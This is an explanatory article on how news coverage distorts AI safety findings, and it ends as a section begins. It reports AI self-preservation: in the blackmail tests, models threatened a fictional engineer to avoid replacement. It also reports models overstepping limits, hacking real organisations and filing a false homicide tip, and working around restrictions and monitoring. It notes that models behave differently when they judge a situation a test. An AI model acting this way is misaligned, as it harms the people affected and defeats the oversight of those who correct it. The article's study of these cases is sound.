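# How news coverage distorts public understanding of AI safety research

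## What AI safety studies claim and what counts as distortion

AI safety researchers study whether AI systems behave as intended, how they could cause serious harm, and how to prevent it. The companies that build the systems do much of this research, alongside government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and independent evaluators such as METR. They publish their results in technical papers, blog posts and system cards, the reports a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and their results. Most people learn of the findings from news stories, headlines and social media feeds rather than from these documents, and those accounts can differ from what the researchers found.

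Distortion is a mismatch between what the evidence supports and what a story says or a reader concludes. It can make findings seem more alarming or more reassuring than they are. Spotting it requires some knowledge of what the evidence supports, which depends on the kind of study.

### Kinds of result

In a stress test, researchers construct a situation to see whether they can get a model to misbehave. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues built 11 such situations for the UK AI Security Institute (*Propensity Inference*, 2026). In one, an AI assistant that sorts messages for a chief executive can suppress a message recommending that the company stop using the AI. The researchers typically saw no misbehaviour in their first versions, so they changed the scenarios until some appeared. They consider this acceptable for showing that a safeguard can fail, but warn that it makes conclusions about causes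 unreliable. Suppose a team adjusts a scenario containing a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then removes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Because the team had tuned the scenario to produce misbehaviour with the threat present, any later change was likely to reduce it.

A successful stress test shows that a behaviour can occur. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a critique of research on deceptive AI, quotes a team that had watched a model conceal insider trading in a simulated company. The team called its result an "existence proof" and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice.

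Capability measurements show what a model can do, which is different from what it tends to do (its propensity). *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that can teach someone to make a bioweapon but refrains from doing so. Capability figures are also easy to misread. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Readers so often mistake it for the time an AI can work alone that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* corrects the misreading in its list of common questions. The figure is also rough. In January, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

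An incident report describes harm or misbehaviour that nobody set out to produce. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, analysed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The prompts ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Such a report establishes that something happened under stated conditions, at least as often as the investigators found it. Investigators can miss incidents, as Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 transcripts missed the fourth. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, but these came largely from testing and training, so four in 481 million does not measure how often such incidents happen in ordinary use.

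Expert forecasts are collected opinions, not measurements of risk. If the median respondent to a survey gives a 5% chance of some catastrophe by 2100, a journalist can report the figure as opinion, and should add who the respondents were, how the question was worded and how much they disagreed.

### Test rates and deployment rates

Readers most want to know the deployment rate, which is how often a behaviour occurs when people use the model in ordinary conditions. Stress tests do not measure this rate, as an invented example shows.

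Researchers write a scenario in which an AI office assistant can hide a mistake from its manager. They run it 100 times, and the model hides the mistake in 80. Let *p* be the share of real conversations that resemble the scenario, and *q* the rate at which the model hides mistakes in all other conversations. If the model behaves in real cases as it did in the test, then

deployment rate = 0.8 × *p* + *q* × (1 − *p*)

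The model hid its mistake in 80 of 100 runs, a rate of 0.8. The experiment did not measure *p*, the share of real conversations that resemble the scenario, or *q*, the rate at which the model hides mistakes in other conversations, so its result is compatible with very different deployment rates. If *p* is one in a million and *q* is zero, the deployment rate is 0.8 per million conversations. If *p* is one in a hundred instead, the rate is 8,000 per million. If *p* is one in a million but *q* is 1%, the rate is about 10,000 per million.

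The assumption that models act alike in tests and in use is shaky, because a model that can distinguish the two may behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as coming from tests or from real users. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations.

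Anthropic encountered the invented example's problem in real research. When its researchers re-created one of the cybersecurity incidents as a test, the Claude Mythos 5 model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The researchers were cautious about generalising from a simulation and judged such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack.

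Measuring how often models misbehave in deployment requires data from deployment. *Wink* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, examined 42,920 real user sessions and found misbehaviour in about 29% of them. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model used a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search in 35 of every 100,000 responses. These figures do not conflict, because *Wink* counted whole sessions and several kinds of misbehaviour, most of it presumably mundane, while Williams and colleagues counted single responses and one kind. Readers learn very little from a news story that gives either figure without explaining what was counted.

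Results that find no problem need the same care. If the invented assistant had hidden nothing in 100 runs, its true rate in that scenario could still be 3%, since a 3% rate yields no cases in 100 runs about one time in twenty. OpenAI applies this arithmetic on its alignment blog to samples of 100,000 conversations, where a true rate of about 0.003% gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. This is a reason to doubt reassuring claims, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a hidden danger exists.

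### From experiment to reader

Claims like these depend on qualifiers, the words or sentences that limit a claim by giving its conditions, its uncertainty or the population it covers. Several people usually relay a finding before it reaches the public, and any of them can leave out qualifiers.

| Stage | Who controls it | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Researchers | Versions of the scenario that produced nothing |
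| Paper or system card | Researchers, and the company if they work for one | Prompts, transcripts, unsuccessful comparisons |
| Company post or press release | Communications staff, often with the researchers' approval | Limits and unfavourable results |
| News article | Reporter and editor | Set-up, sample size, what the percentage is a percentage of |
| Headline | Often an editor other than the reporter | Nearly every qualifier |
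| Feed | The platform's ranking system, and users who share | The article itself, for anyone who does not click |
| Reader | The reader | Whatever memory does not keep |

The OpenAI paper is a useful example because what was lost in coverage made its findings sound more reassuring. Williams and colleagues were testing a way to forecast how often a model would misbehave after release. They took past conversations with real users, had an unreleased model rewrite the last response, and counted the misbehaviour. One test was whether the method could predict if a given misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and that could be compared with the company's older tests, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%). Among all behaviours with changes that large, it was right 84% of the time. The team had also registered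 in advance the hypothesis that its forecasts would beat the simple assumption that nothing changes from one model to the next. The data did not support this, and the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

OpenAI's post about the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports the good results on large changes and some big errors, but leaves out the failed hypothesis. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* then reported that the simulation had "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time". The word "trends" still hints that the figure is about direction, but the article omits the 13 cases. A later headline on the programmers' site DEV Community read *OpenAI DeploymentSim predicts GPT-5 errors 92% of the time pre-launch*. Someone who saw only that headline could reasonably think that OpenAI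 foresees nine in ten of its models' failures. Its researchers had warned, however, that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not show up in a simulation of one million.

People disagree about who is responsible for such losses. Cutts (2026), in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?*, describes a dispute over a University of California, Berkeley press release with a headline saying that ten minutes of AI use "erodes your ability to persist at hard things". In the study, people who lost access to AI after using it for ten minutes on fractions and reading questions gave up sooner than people who never had it, and wrong answers carried no penalty. One of the study's authors blamed the press. The biologist Carl Bergstrom replied that the researchers were at fault because university press offices, unlike newspapers, let researchers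 vet the text. Cutts agrees with Bergstrom about press releases but adds that scientists have no comparable control over the news media. Reporters do not always control their headlines either. The page data for Bonifacic's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), a story on the technology site Engadget, list a "headline approver" who is not the author.

Some details are lost before any journalist is involved. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 described the model deceiving a worker hired through the site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. As Summerfield and colleagues point out, retellings often omit that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and browsed the web for the model. The prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the researcher steered the model towards the lie. Summerfield and colleagues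 fault both academics and reporters for how the story grew.

### Three tests of distortion

"Distorted" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

Fidelity is how closely a story matches its source. The headline of IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* lacks fidelity because it describes "AI" as hiding dangerous intent "70% of the Time", while the article is about one experimental model.

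Balance is how well coverage as a whole matches the body of research. It can fail even if every story is accurate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers a wide range of safety tests, including tests of coding agents and of responses to prohibited requests. Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, recalls that headlines about the 120-page document used phrases such as "will scheme" and "resorted to blackmail". The second phrase refers to a stress test set in a fictional company. Balance is the hardest of the three to score because someone must decide what the right proportions are. Coverage in proportion to the number of papers would give too little attention to a rare but grave result.

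Accuracy here means whether readers' beliefs are correct, whatever the stories said. Pollsters can measure it only for questions with known answers, such as whether a scenario was fictional. The probability of human extinction has no known correct answer to compare beliefs against.

A story can report its source faithfully and still mislead readers. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic described the first three of its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it took them for part of the simulation. A reporter who repeated this was faithful to the source. In September, Anthropic withdrew the account as too strong. Its researchers had found that Claude Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards the convenient conclusion, and that when they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.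 The faithful July story had therefore left its readers too reassured. After the September report, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still said that the environment had lied to the model by accident and "the model believed it", which was unfaithful to the source as well as too reassuring. Conversely, an exaggerated headline misrepresents its source but doesn't mislead a reader who discounts it.

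A negative tone doesn't show that coverage is distorted. Engadget's headline about the false homicide tip, for example, is alarming but correct. Tone is still relevant because of negativity bias, the tendency to pay more attention to bad news than to equally strong good news, remember it better and give it more weight. This bias may affect which stories editors choose and readers click.

Frames are subtler because they can be built entirely from true sentences. A frame is the selection and emphasis that shape what readers think a story is about and how they judge it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which combines interviews with AI professionals and an analysis of some 370,000 newspaper articles, treats frames as passing back and forth between the profession, the media and the public. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026) objects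 to the "AI goes rogue" frame, arguing that journalists who borrow the companies' humanlike language help to hide the people who designed the systems. It cites Associated Press advice to explain what a system does and who built it. But the opposite frame, which treats the cybersecurity incidents as a story about a badly configured test, leaves out the model's own conduct, which Anthropic judged to be misaligned.

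Researchers test fidelity by tracing single cases and by comparing papers with press releases and news stories. To test balance, they use content analysis, the systematic coding of many news items for topic, tone or frame. Studies of social media feeds show how the mix of stories people see differs from the mix outlets publish. To find the mechanisms of distortion, researchers run experiments on which headlines people click and which details disappear as a story passes from person to person. Polls can show that people are mistaken about AI safety research, but showing that coverage misled them takes an experiment in which different people read different versions of a story.

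## The Claude blackmail test and its headlines

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its system card spent three paragraphs on a test in which the model blackmailed an engineer, and the test soon made headlines at the BBC, Fortune and Axios. Reporters were still writing about it a year later. By then Anthropic had published a larger study of the behaviour and an explanation for it, so readers can trace the finding from the experiment, through the coverage, to the attempted fix.

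### The experiment

Anthropic asked Claude to act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In the system prompt (the text that sets up a model before a conversation begins), Anthropic also told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

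Claude Opus 4 often responded by threatening to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs when the emails described the new system as more capable but with the same values, and more often when they implied that its values were different. Earlier Claude models also resorted to blackmail, but less often.

To elicit blackmail, the researchers had to design a scenario in which the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred to plead for its survival by ethical means, such as emailing decision-makers. Anthropic added that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit" in the final model, though more common than in earlier ones, and that they did not seem to reflect how it behaves in ordinary contexts.

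In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from various developers in similar scenarios. In the best-known one, an AI monitors email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge, where an executive named Kyle Johnson is having an affair and is about to shut the AI down. The researchers also gave the AI a mission. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described a version in which one of the AI's goals was to promote American interests.

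According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the study, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own models.

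Comparison runs help show what drove the behaviour. According to Newstex's *AI models resort to blackmail when threatened*, Claude's blackmail rate fell only to 86% when the threat of replacement was the sole pressure on it. When the researchers removed the threats entirely, none of the models blackmailed anyone.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to work out, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This could mean that tests understate what a model would do in a real deployment. But the researchers did not assign these statements at random, and the statements may not reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Perhaps it called the situation real in the runs where it was playing the part most fully. Both rates are also well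 below the 96% found without this instruction, so the instruction itself probably changed the behaviour too.

### What the 96% measures

One model chose blackmail in 96% of runs of a single scenario. Like the invented office assistant's 80%, this figure does not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has repeatedly said it has not seen the behaviour in deployment.

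A real situation would closely match the scenario only if an AI could send email unsupervised, someone planned to replace it, it had compromising information about the person carrying out the plan, and it had no acceptable way to object. That combination is presumably rare, though nobody has measured how often it occurs.

The figure also counts only blackmail, and some of the runs it leaves out were harmful too. Newstex describes one in which Claude instead emailed Johnson's wife, presenting the message as an automated detection, and another in which Gemini notified everyone in the company. Claude Opus 4's published blackmail rate rose from 84% in May to 96% in June, when the same model was tested in a different scenario.

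### The headlines

The first stories appeared before the June study, so reporters had little more than the system card to work from. Six of their headlines left out that the company, the engineer and the affair were invented, and that the model had only two options.

The opening lines varied more. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* began cautiously, with Anthropic's statement that tests showed the model was "sometimes" willing to take extremely harmful actions. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, Nolan (2025) wrote that the model "often resorts to blackmail when threatened with being replaced", below a summary describing the test as fictional. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) opened with the model's ability to scheme, deceive and attempt blackmail "when faced with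 shutdown".

Fox Business' *AI system resorts to blackmail when its developers try to replace it* said the model has the ability to blackmail developers and "isn't afraid to use it", although the subheadline described the affair as fabricated. TechCrunch's story, as Slashdot's *Anthropic's New AI Model Turns To Blackmail* quotes it, opened by saying the model "frequently tries to blackmail developers" who threaten to replace it, and introduced the fictional company in the second paragraph.

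The most exaggerated headline was Entrepreneur's "New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You If You Try to Shut It Down" (Shibu, 2025), which turned a rate from one scenario into a prediction about the reader. The line beneath it did explain that the 84% rate came from a scenario where the model had to choose between blackmail and deactivation. Axios left this important condition out of its story.

The table shows which qualifiers appeared in the six headlines and in the full text of three of the stories.

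| Qualifier | Six headlines | BBC | Nolan | Axios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional setting | None | Yes | Yes | Partly: "fictional emails" |
| Only two options | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instruction to consider its goals or long-term consequences | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rare and difficult to elicit | None | Yes | No | No |
| Other companies' models do it too | None | Yes | No | No |
| No known case in deployment | None | Partly: generally safe behaviour | No | No |

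Timing explains some of the gaps in the last two rows. The comparison with other companies' models came out in June, and the BBC mentioned those models earlier only because it quoted a post on X by Aengus Lynch, a safety researcher. But the system card did say that the behaviour seemed absent from ordinary contexts, and any of the reporters could have included that.

Axios's coverage shows how small choices in a story can mislead readers. It reported that the model "did start with less drastic efforts", which sounds favourable to the model. Readers could take this to mean that the model tried gentler methods and escalated when they failed, but Anthropic had built the scenario so that no gentler method could work.

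Axios also quoted Apollo Research, an outside group that had tested an early version of the model. Apollo had seen it try to write self-propagating worms, fabricate legal documents and leave hidden notes for future copies of itself. Axios ended the quotation partway through Apollo's sentence in the system card, omitting the qualifier that these attempts "would likely not have been effective in practice". Axios did say that Apollo had tested an early version, and it reported Anthropic executives' argument that the released model was safe.

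Anthropic believed that the final model behaved about as well as other deployed models in such scenarios, but it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final version. A story that reported the problem as fixed would therefore also have gone beyond the evidence.

The finding also entered a public database, the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the AI-generated summary in the entry *AI Models Defy Shutdown* (2025), models "issued blackmail threats against engineers". The summary mentions research experiments but omits that the engineers were fictional. Someone who counted the monitor's entries as real events would include this test.

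Some later coverage restored the missing test conditions. In its June coverage of the 16-model study, Fortune (2025) called the original test "highly engineered" and explained that the model had only two real options. In August, the Ars Technica article *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people* criticised the earlier headlines as sensational and quoted the system card on the restricted options. It also said the researchers had told the model that its ethical approaches had already failed. Anthropic's description of the test in the system card includes no such instruction, so the article may have made the experiment sound more rigged than it was.

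Scientists can also omit qualifiers. In a lecture at the Royal Institution in July 2025, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton described a chatbot that copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it, and said it "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) checked the story against transcripts from Apollo Research and found that a human had given the chatbot a goal to care about. Summerfield and colleagues quote an Apollo experiment whose prompt used the words "Nothing else matters" about the model's goal.

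### Are such tests too contrived?

Summerfield and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would hold even if the coverage had been accurate. The researchers gave the model an objective, created an unethical way to achieve it and blocked the others. When the model took the unethical option, they treated this as evidence of "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers do not want. In supplementary material to the June study, the Anthropic team acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. Summerfield and colleagues argue that the result shows models can behave harmfully but provides little evidence of how inclined they are to do so, since nobody knows what they would do in a less contrived scenario.

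They also suspect that a model's behavior often seems menacing because of the story used in the test. Suppose researchers instruct a model to recommend dessert A and then let it learn that dessert B is better. Nobody worries if it wavers between the two, but if it wavers in the same way between finishing a task and shutting itself down, researchers report that it resists shutdown. A good control would therefore keep the conflict between instructions and remove the dramatic story. The comparison runs in the June study removed the threat to the model instead, so they only partly answer this criticism.

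The Internet Governance Project, a policy research group, argues in a February 2026 essay that safety researchers need to find evidence of danger much as doctoral students need a statistically significant result. In its view, alarming findings keep the field funded and in the public eye, while a finding that models are merely scaled-up computing infrastructure would never reach the front page. The essay mainly criticizes a Wall Street Journal story about an AI agent that "bullied" a Denver engineer, but it extends the argument to demonstrations of models turning on people who try to switch them off.

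A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team lends some support to this. Willison (2026) quotes them telling the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that "the point of the blackmail exercise was to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". If so, the researchers wanted a story that would spread, and it is hard to blame reporters alone when it spread without the test's conditions.

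A result can be true even if the researchers wanted a vivid one. Defenders of the experiment usually call it a stress test, which shows what a model can do under pressure, much as a crash test shows what happens to a car at a speed its owner may never reach. They accept that the scenario was unrealistic but say that a model should not blackmail anyone even then. They consider the two-option design sensible because it shows what the model does when compromise is impossible.

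The Internet Governance Project overreaches in claiming that evidence of autonomy disappears once the instructions are public, because these often give the machine conflicting objectives. Anthropic's published set-up did not instruct Claude to blackmail anyone, yet Claude did so in 86% of runs when the threat of replacement was the only pressure. Summerfield and colleagues make a stronger case, because they object to conclusions about how inclined models are to misbehave and do not deny that the behaviour occurred. They also reject the argument that the stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, since weak studies could damage the credibility of the whole field.

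The test did have a practical use, which became clear in 2026, when Anthropic traced the behaviour to a gap in its safety training.

### The cost of publishing

A company that publishes an embarrassing test may suffer for it while a more secretive competitor does not. Nolan noted that when Claude Opus 4 came out, Google and OpenAI had both faced criticism for late or missing safety reports. Anthropic had released a full report, and the headlines tied blackmail to its model. A month later, the June study found that Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail as often as Claude Opus 4, but by then the coverage was about Claude. If disclosure brings such headlines, companies have a reason to run fewer of these tests or to describe them in duller language.

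Anthropic has shown little sign of such an effect. It published the 16-model study within weeks and the explanation a year later. In another 2026 report, it described four more failures in simulations, including AI agents that covertly changed code or helped users commit fraud, and stated that these were not real-world incidents. But Anthropic has built much of its reputation on safety, so its continued publishing is weak evidence of what other companies would do.

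Alarming coverage may even help a model developer. The Internet Governance Project saw the Wall Street Journal story as evidence of a public relations campaign by one. Finding out whether bad press suppresses research would require comparing the tests companies run with those they publish, and outsiders cannot see the unpublished ones.

### The explanation and the fix

On May 8, 2026, Anthropic published three accounts of why the models had resorted to blackmail: a technical post, a shorter public post and a thread on X. They differed in emphasis.

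The technical post *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the blackmail mainly to gaps in safety training. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, then train it further to behave well. For the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the training on good behaviour consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model did not use tools such as email. This training did not cover the blackmail scenario, so the researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned from text, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go. They describe science fiction as the "most likely" source of its expectations about how AI behaves.

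Two experiments support the science-fiction explanation. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were tied to the name Claude. And when the researchers trained a model on invented stories about well-behaved AI, none written to be about blackmail, it misbehaved less. The second result does not prove the explanation, because such stories can reduce misbehavior whatever its cause. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure exactly why the stories work.

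The researchers first tried to fix the behaviour by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, including the blackmail test, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values and ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. They then got the same improvement with a much smaller set of conversations in which the AI advises a user facing an ethical dilemma.

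The public version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has a perfect score on the blackmail test, whereas Opus 4 had blackmailed up to 96% of the time. It calls the scenarios experimental and the dilemmas fictional but does not mention that the model had only two options, which the BBC had reported.

Kutasov and colleagues caution that a perfect score, meaning no blackmail, applies to their current tests and does not guarantee safety in every situation. They disclose that Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the test. Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed at a rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The researchers used older models for most of their experiments partly because these could not have read about the test.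 Newer models might have read about it and might recognise it.

News coverage followed the thread on X. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's statement there that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil ...". The public post does not contain that wording. In the next sentence on X, Anthropic said its later training had made the behaviour neither worse nor better, which is the closest the quoted passage comes to the technical post's main finding.

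Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) described the test's setting as theoretical in its first sentence and pointed readers to the technical post. Siddell (2026), in *AI threatened to blackmail human user after turning evil*, told GB News readers that an AI had threatened "its human user" after reading too much science fiction. The article mentioned the fictional company a few lines later, but the user was also fictional.

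The Next Web treated the 96% figure carefully, explaining that the models had been "set up" and doubting that the explanation was complete. But it wrongly described the fix as stories in which AI characters face the same kinds of scenario and choose differently. The stories that Kutasov and colleagues describe were not about such scenarios. This matters because the researchers wanted to show that good behaviour could carry over to situations absent from the training.

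None of these four headlines mentions that newer models no longer resort to blackmail in the test. They lead with the cause or repeat the threat, so someone who read only the headlines in May 2025 and May 2026 would have learned twice that Claude blackmails people.

These headlines cannot show whether the fix received less coverage than the original finding. Determining that would require counting stories in a news archive, using the same search terms over equal periods, and preferably measuring how many people read them. The comparison would still be uneven, because the finding was released with the launch of a major model, while the fix was announced in a blog post. Many stories about the fix also retold the blackmail, so a simple count would include them in both totals.

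## Coverage of AI incidents and extinction warnings in 2026

The engineer whom Claude blackmailed was fictional, but in 2026 reporters had real events to cover. AI models acted on the websites and computers of real organisations, and researchers inside the leading companies said publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Reporters covering these events could no longer mislead readers by omitting that the setting was fictional, but they could still get wrong who said something, when it happened or why. Readers can check many of those details against the original statements.

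### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented and carried out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes, citing Anthropic's account, that there was no description to match.

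Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Two days later the company published a report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which covers four kinds of behaviour: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get past limits on the model's web tool. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as significantly less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed in July and September.

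Anthropic named none of the organisations and withheld details of each case. The Philadelphia police issued their own statement, which gave reporters a named agency and an official reaction. A model running commands on somebody else's server is arguably the more worrying behaviour, but reporters had much less to write about it.

Reporters got the central fact of the tip right, and it was alarming without exaggeration. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) attributed the claim to the police in its headline. The local station FOX 29 included the outcome in its headline, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). An hour earlier, Fox Business had published a more dramatic version, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account* (Sinkewicz, 2026). "Eyewitness" is defensible because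 the tip describes a sighting, but a reader could picture a witness to the killing, while the model claimed only to have seen someone in the area.

The technology site Futurism was less accurate. Its story was headlined *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026), but the police statement used milder language, calling the delay "unacceptable". The story dates Anthropic's call to the police to October 8, one day after it took place. It also calls the model "unspecified" and says the company had not publicly responded, but Anthropic's report, which names the model, is time-stamped about five hours before the story.

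Futurism's readers were most likely to misunderstand the delay. The page's short description for search engines says the police were not told "for months". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. Landymore gives both of the company's dates in the article, so its readers could work out the two intervals. Someone who saw only the description would probably conclude that Anthropic had known for months and kept quiet. The police encouraged this reading by describing a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", which merges the two intervals.

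Two accurate statements can together create a false one, as a headline from the small site Novaknown shows. *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) continues "It Filed a Fake Murder Tip With Police." Anthropic had told the model never to submit anything destructive, log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases. But Anthropic ended the sentence about these instructions in its report by saying that they "did not rule out form submissions". ABC News quoted the sentence in full, while Novaknown's headline leaves out the ending and so describes a model defying an order.

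The model defied an order only if a false tip counts as destructive. It arguably does, since investigators might waste time on it or approach an innocent person. Anthropic lists the case among forms that Claude should not have submitted, so it does not treat the gap in the instructions as an excuse. An accurate account would mention both the gap and the misconduct.

*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. This explanation fits the reported behaviours as a whole, but it fits the Philadelphia tip poorly because nothing appears to have blocked the model in that run. A reader who applies it to the tip will wrongly imagine a model forcing its way past an obstacle, when Claude had made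 up both the task and the evidence.

Reassurance can also go too far. Anthropic itself rated the impact as "minimal". The police agreed that their safeguards had limited it, but said this did not "diminish the seriousness" of an AI presenting invented information as a person's knowledge of a homicide. ABC News reports that the police have not explained why the tip went to spam, so nobody outside the department can say whether the next one would. The model did nothing to make its tip harmless. Anthropic evidently saw a wider problem, since it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring caught such behaviour.

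### Break-ins and outages

In July 2026, OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, a serious incident that later led to a lawsuit. Days after OpenAI disclosed it, Anthropic announced the first three break-ins by its own models. The next day's Associated Press headline, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), gave the event, the source and the setting. Fortune's headline that day, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026), presented the break-ins as an escape.

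The internet connection had been left open by mistake, so there was no escape in the ordinary sense. "Broke out" also suggests that the model wanted to be somewhere else. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported that the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises, did not try to coordinate with other agents and did not hide what they had done. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Fortune's headline is therefore right that Claude hacked three companies but wrong about how it happened, and the error makes the models sound more purposeful than the evidence shows.

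The outages of November 2026 were harder to report on because their link to AI was uncertain. Between November 11 and 17, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. So many failures in one week, after a summer of AI break-ins, naturally made people think of AI. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026), reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

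AI was indirectly linked to at least one of the outages. AI tools have found so many software flaws that organisations are racing to patch them, and a hurried patch can break a system. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. Reporting that "AI took down the NSA" would therefore be a distortion, because people installing patches caused the outage, but so would reporting that AI had nothing to do with any of the outages.

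The Associated Press article contains the information a careful reader needs, and its headline is accurate, since outages were piling up and AI does raise the stakes of software repair. But putting the two in one sentence invites readers to assume that one caused the other, and many people see only the headline. The official denials also deserve some caution. "No evidence of a link" a few days after a failure reflects only what investigators have found so far, and companies have reasons to prefer a dull explanation for their own breakdowns. A reporter can only attribute the denial, date it and follow up if the finding changes.

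### Coxon's resignation

The September warnings were statements of opinion, with no incident to investigate. The accuracy of a story about them therefore depends on whether it states each opinion correctly, attributes it to the right person, and includes its qualifications.

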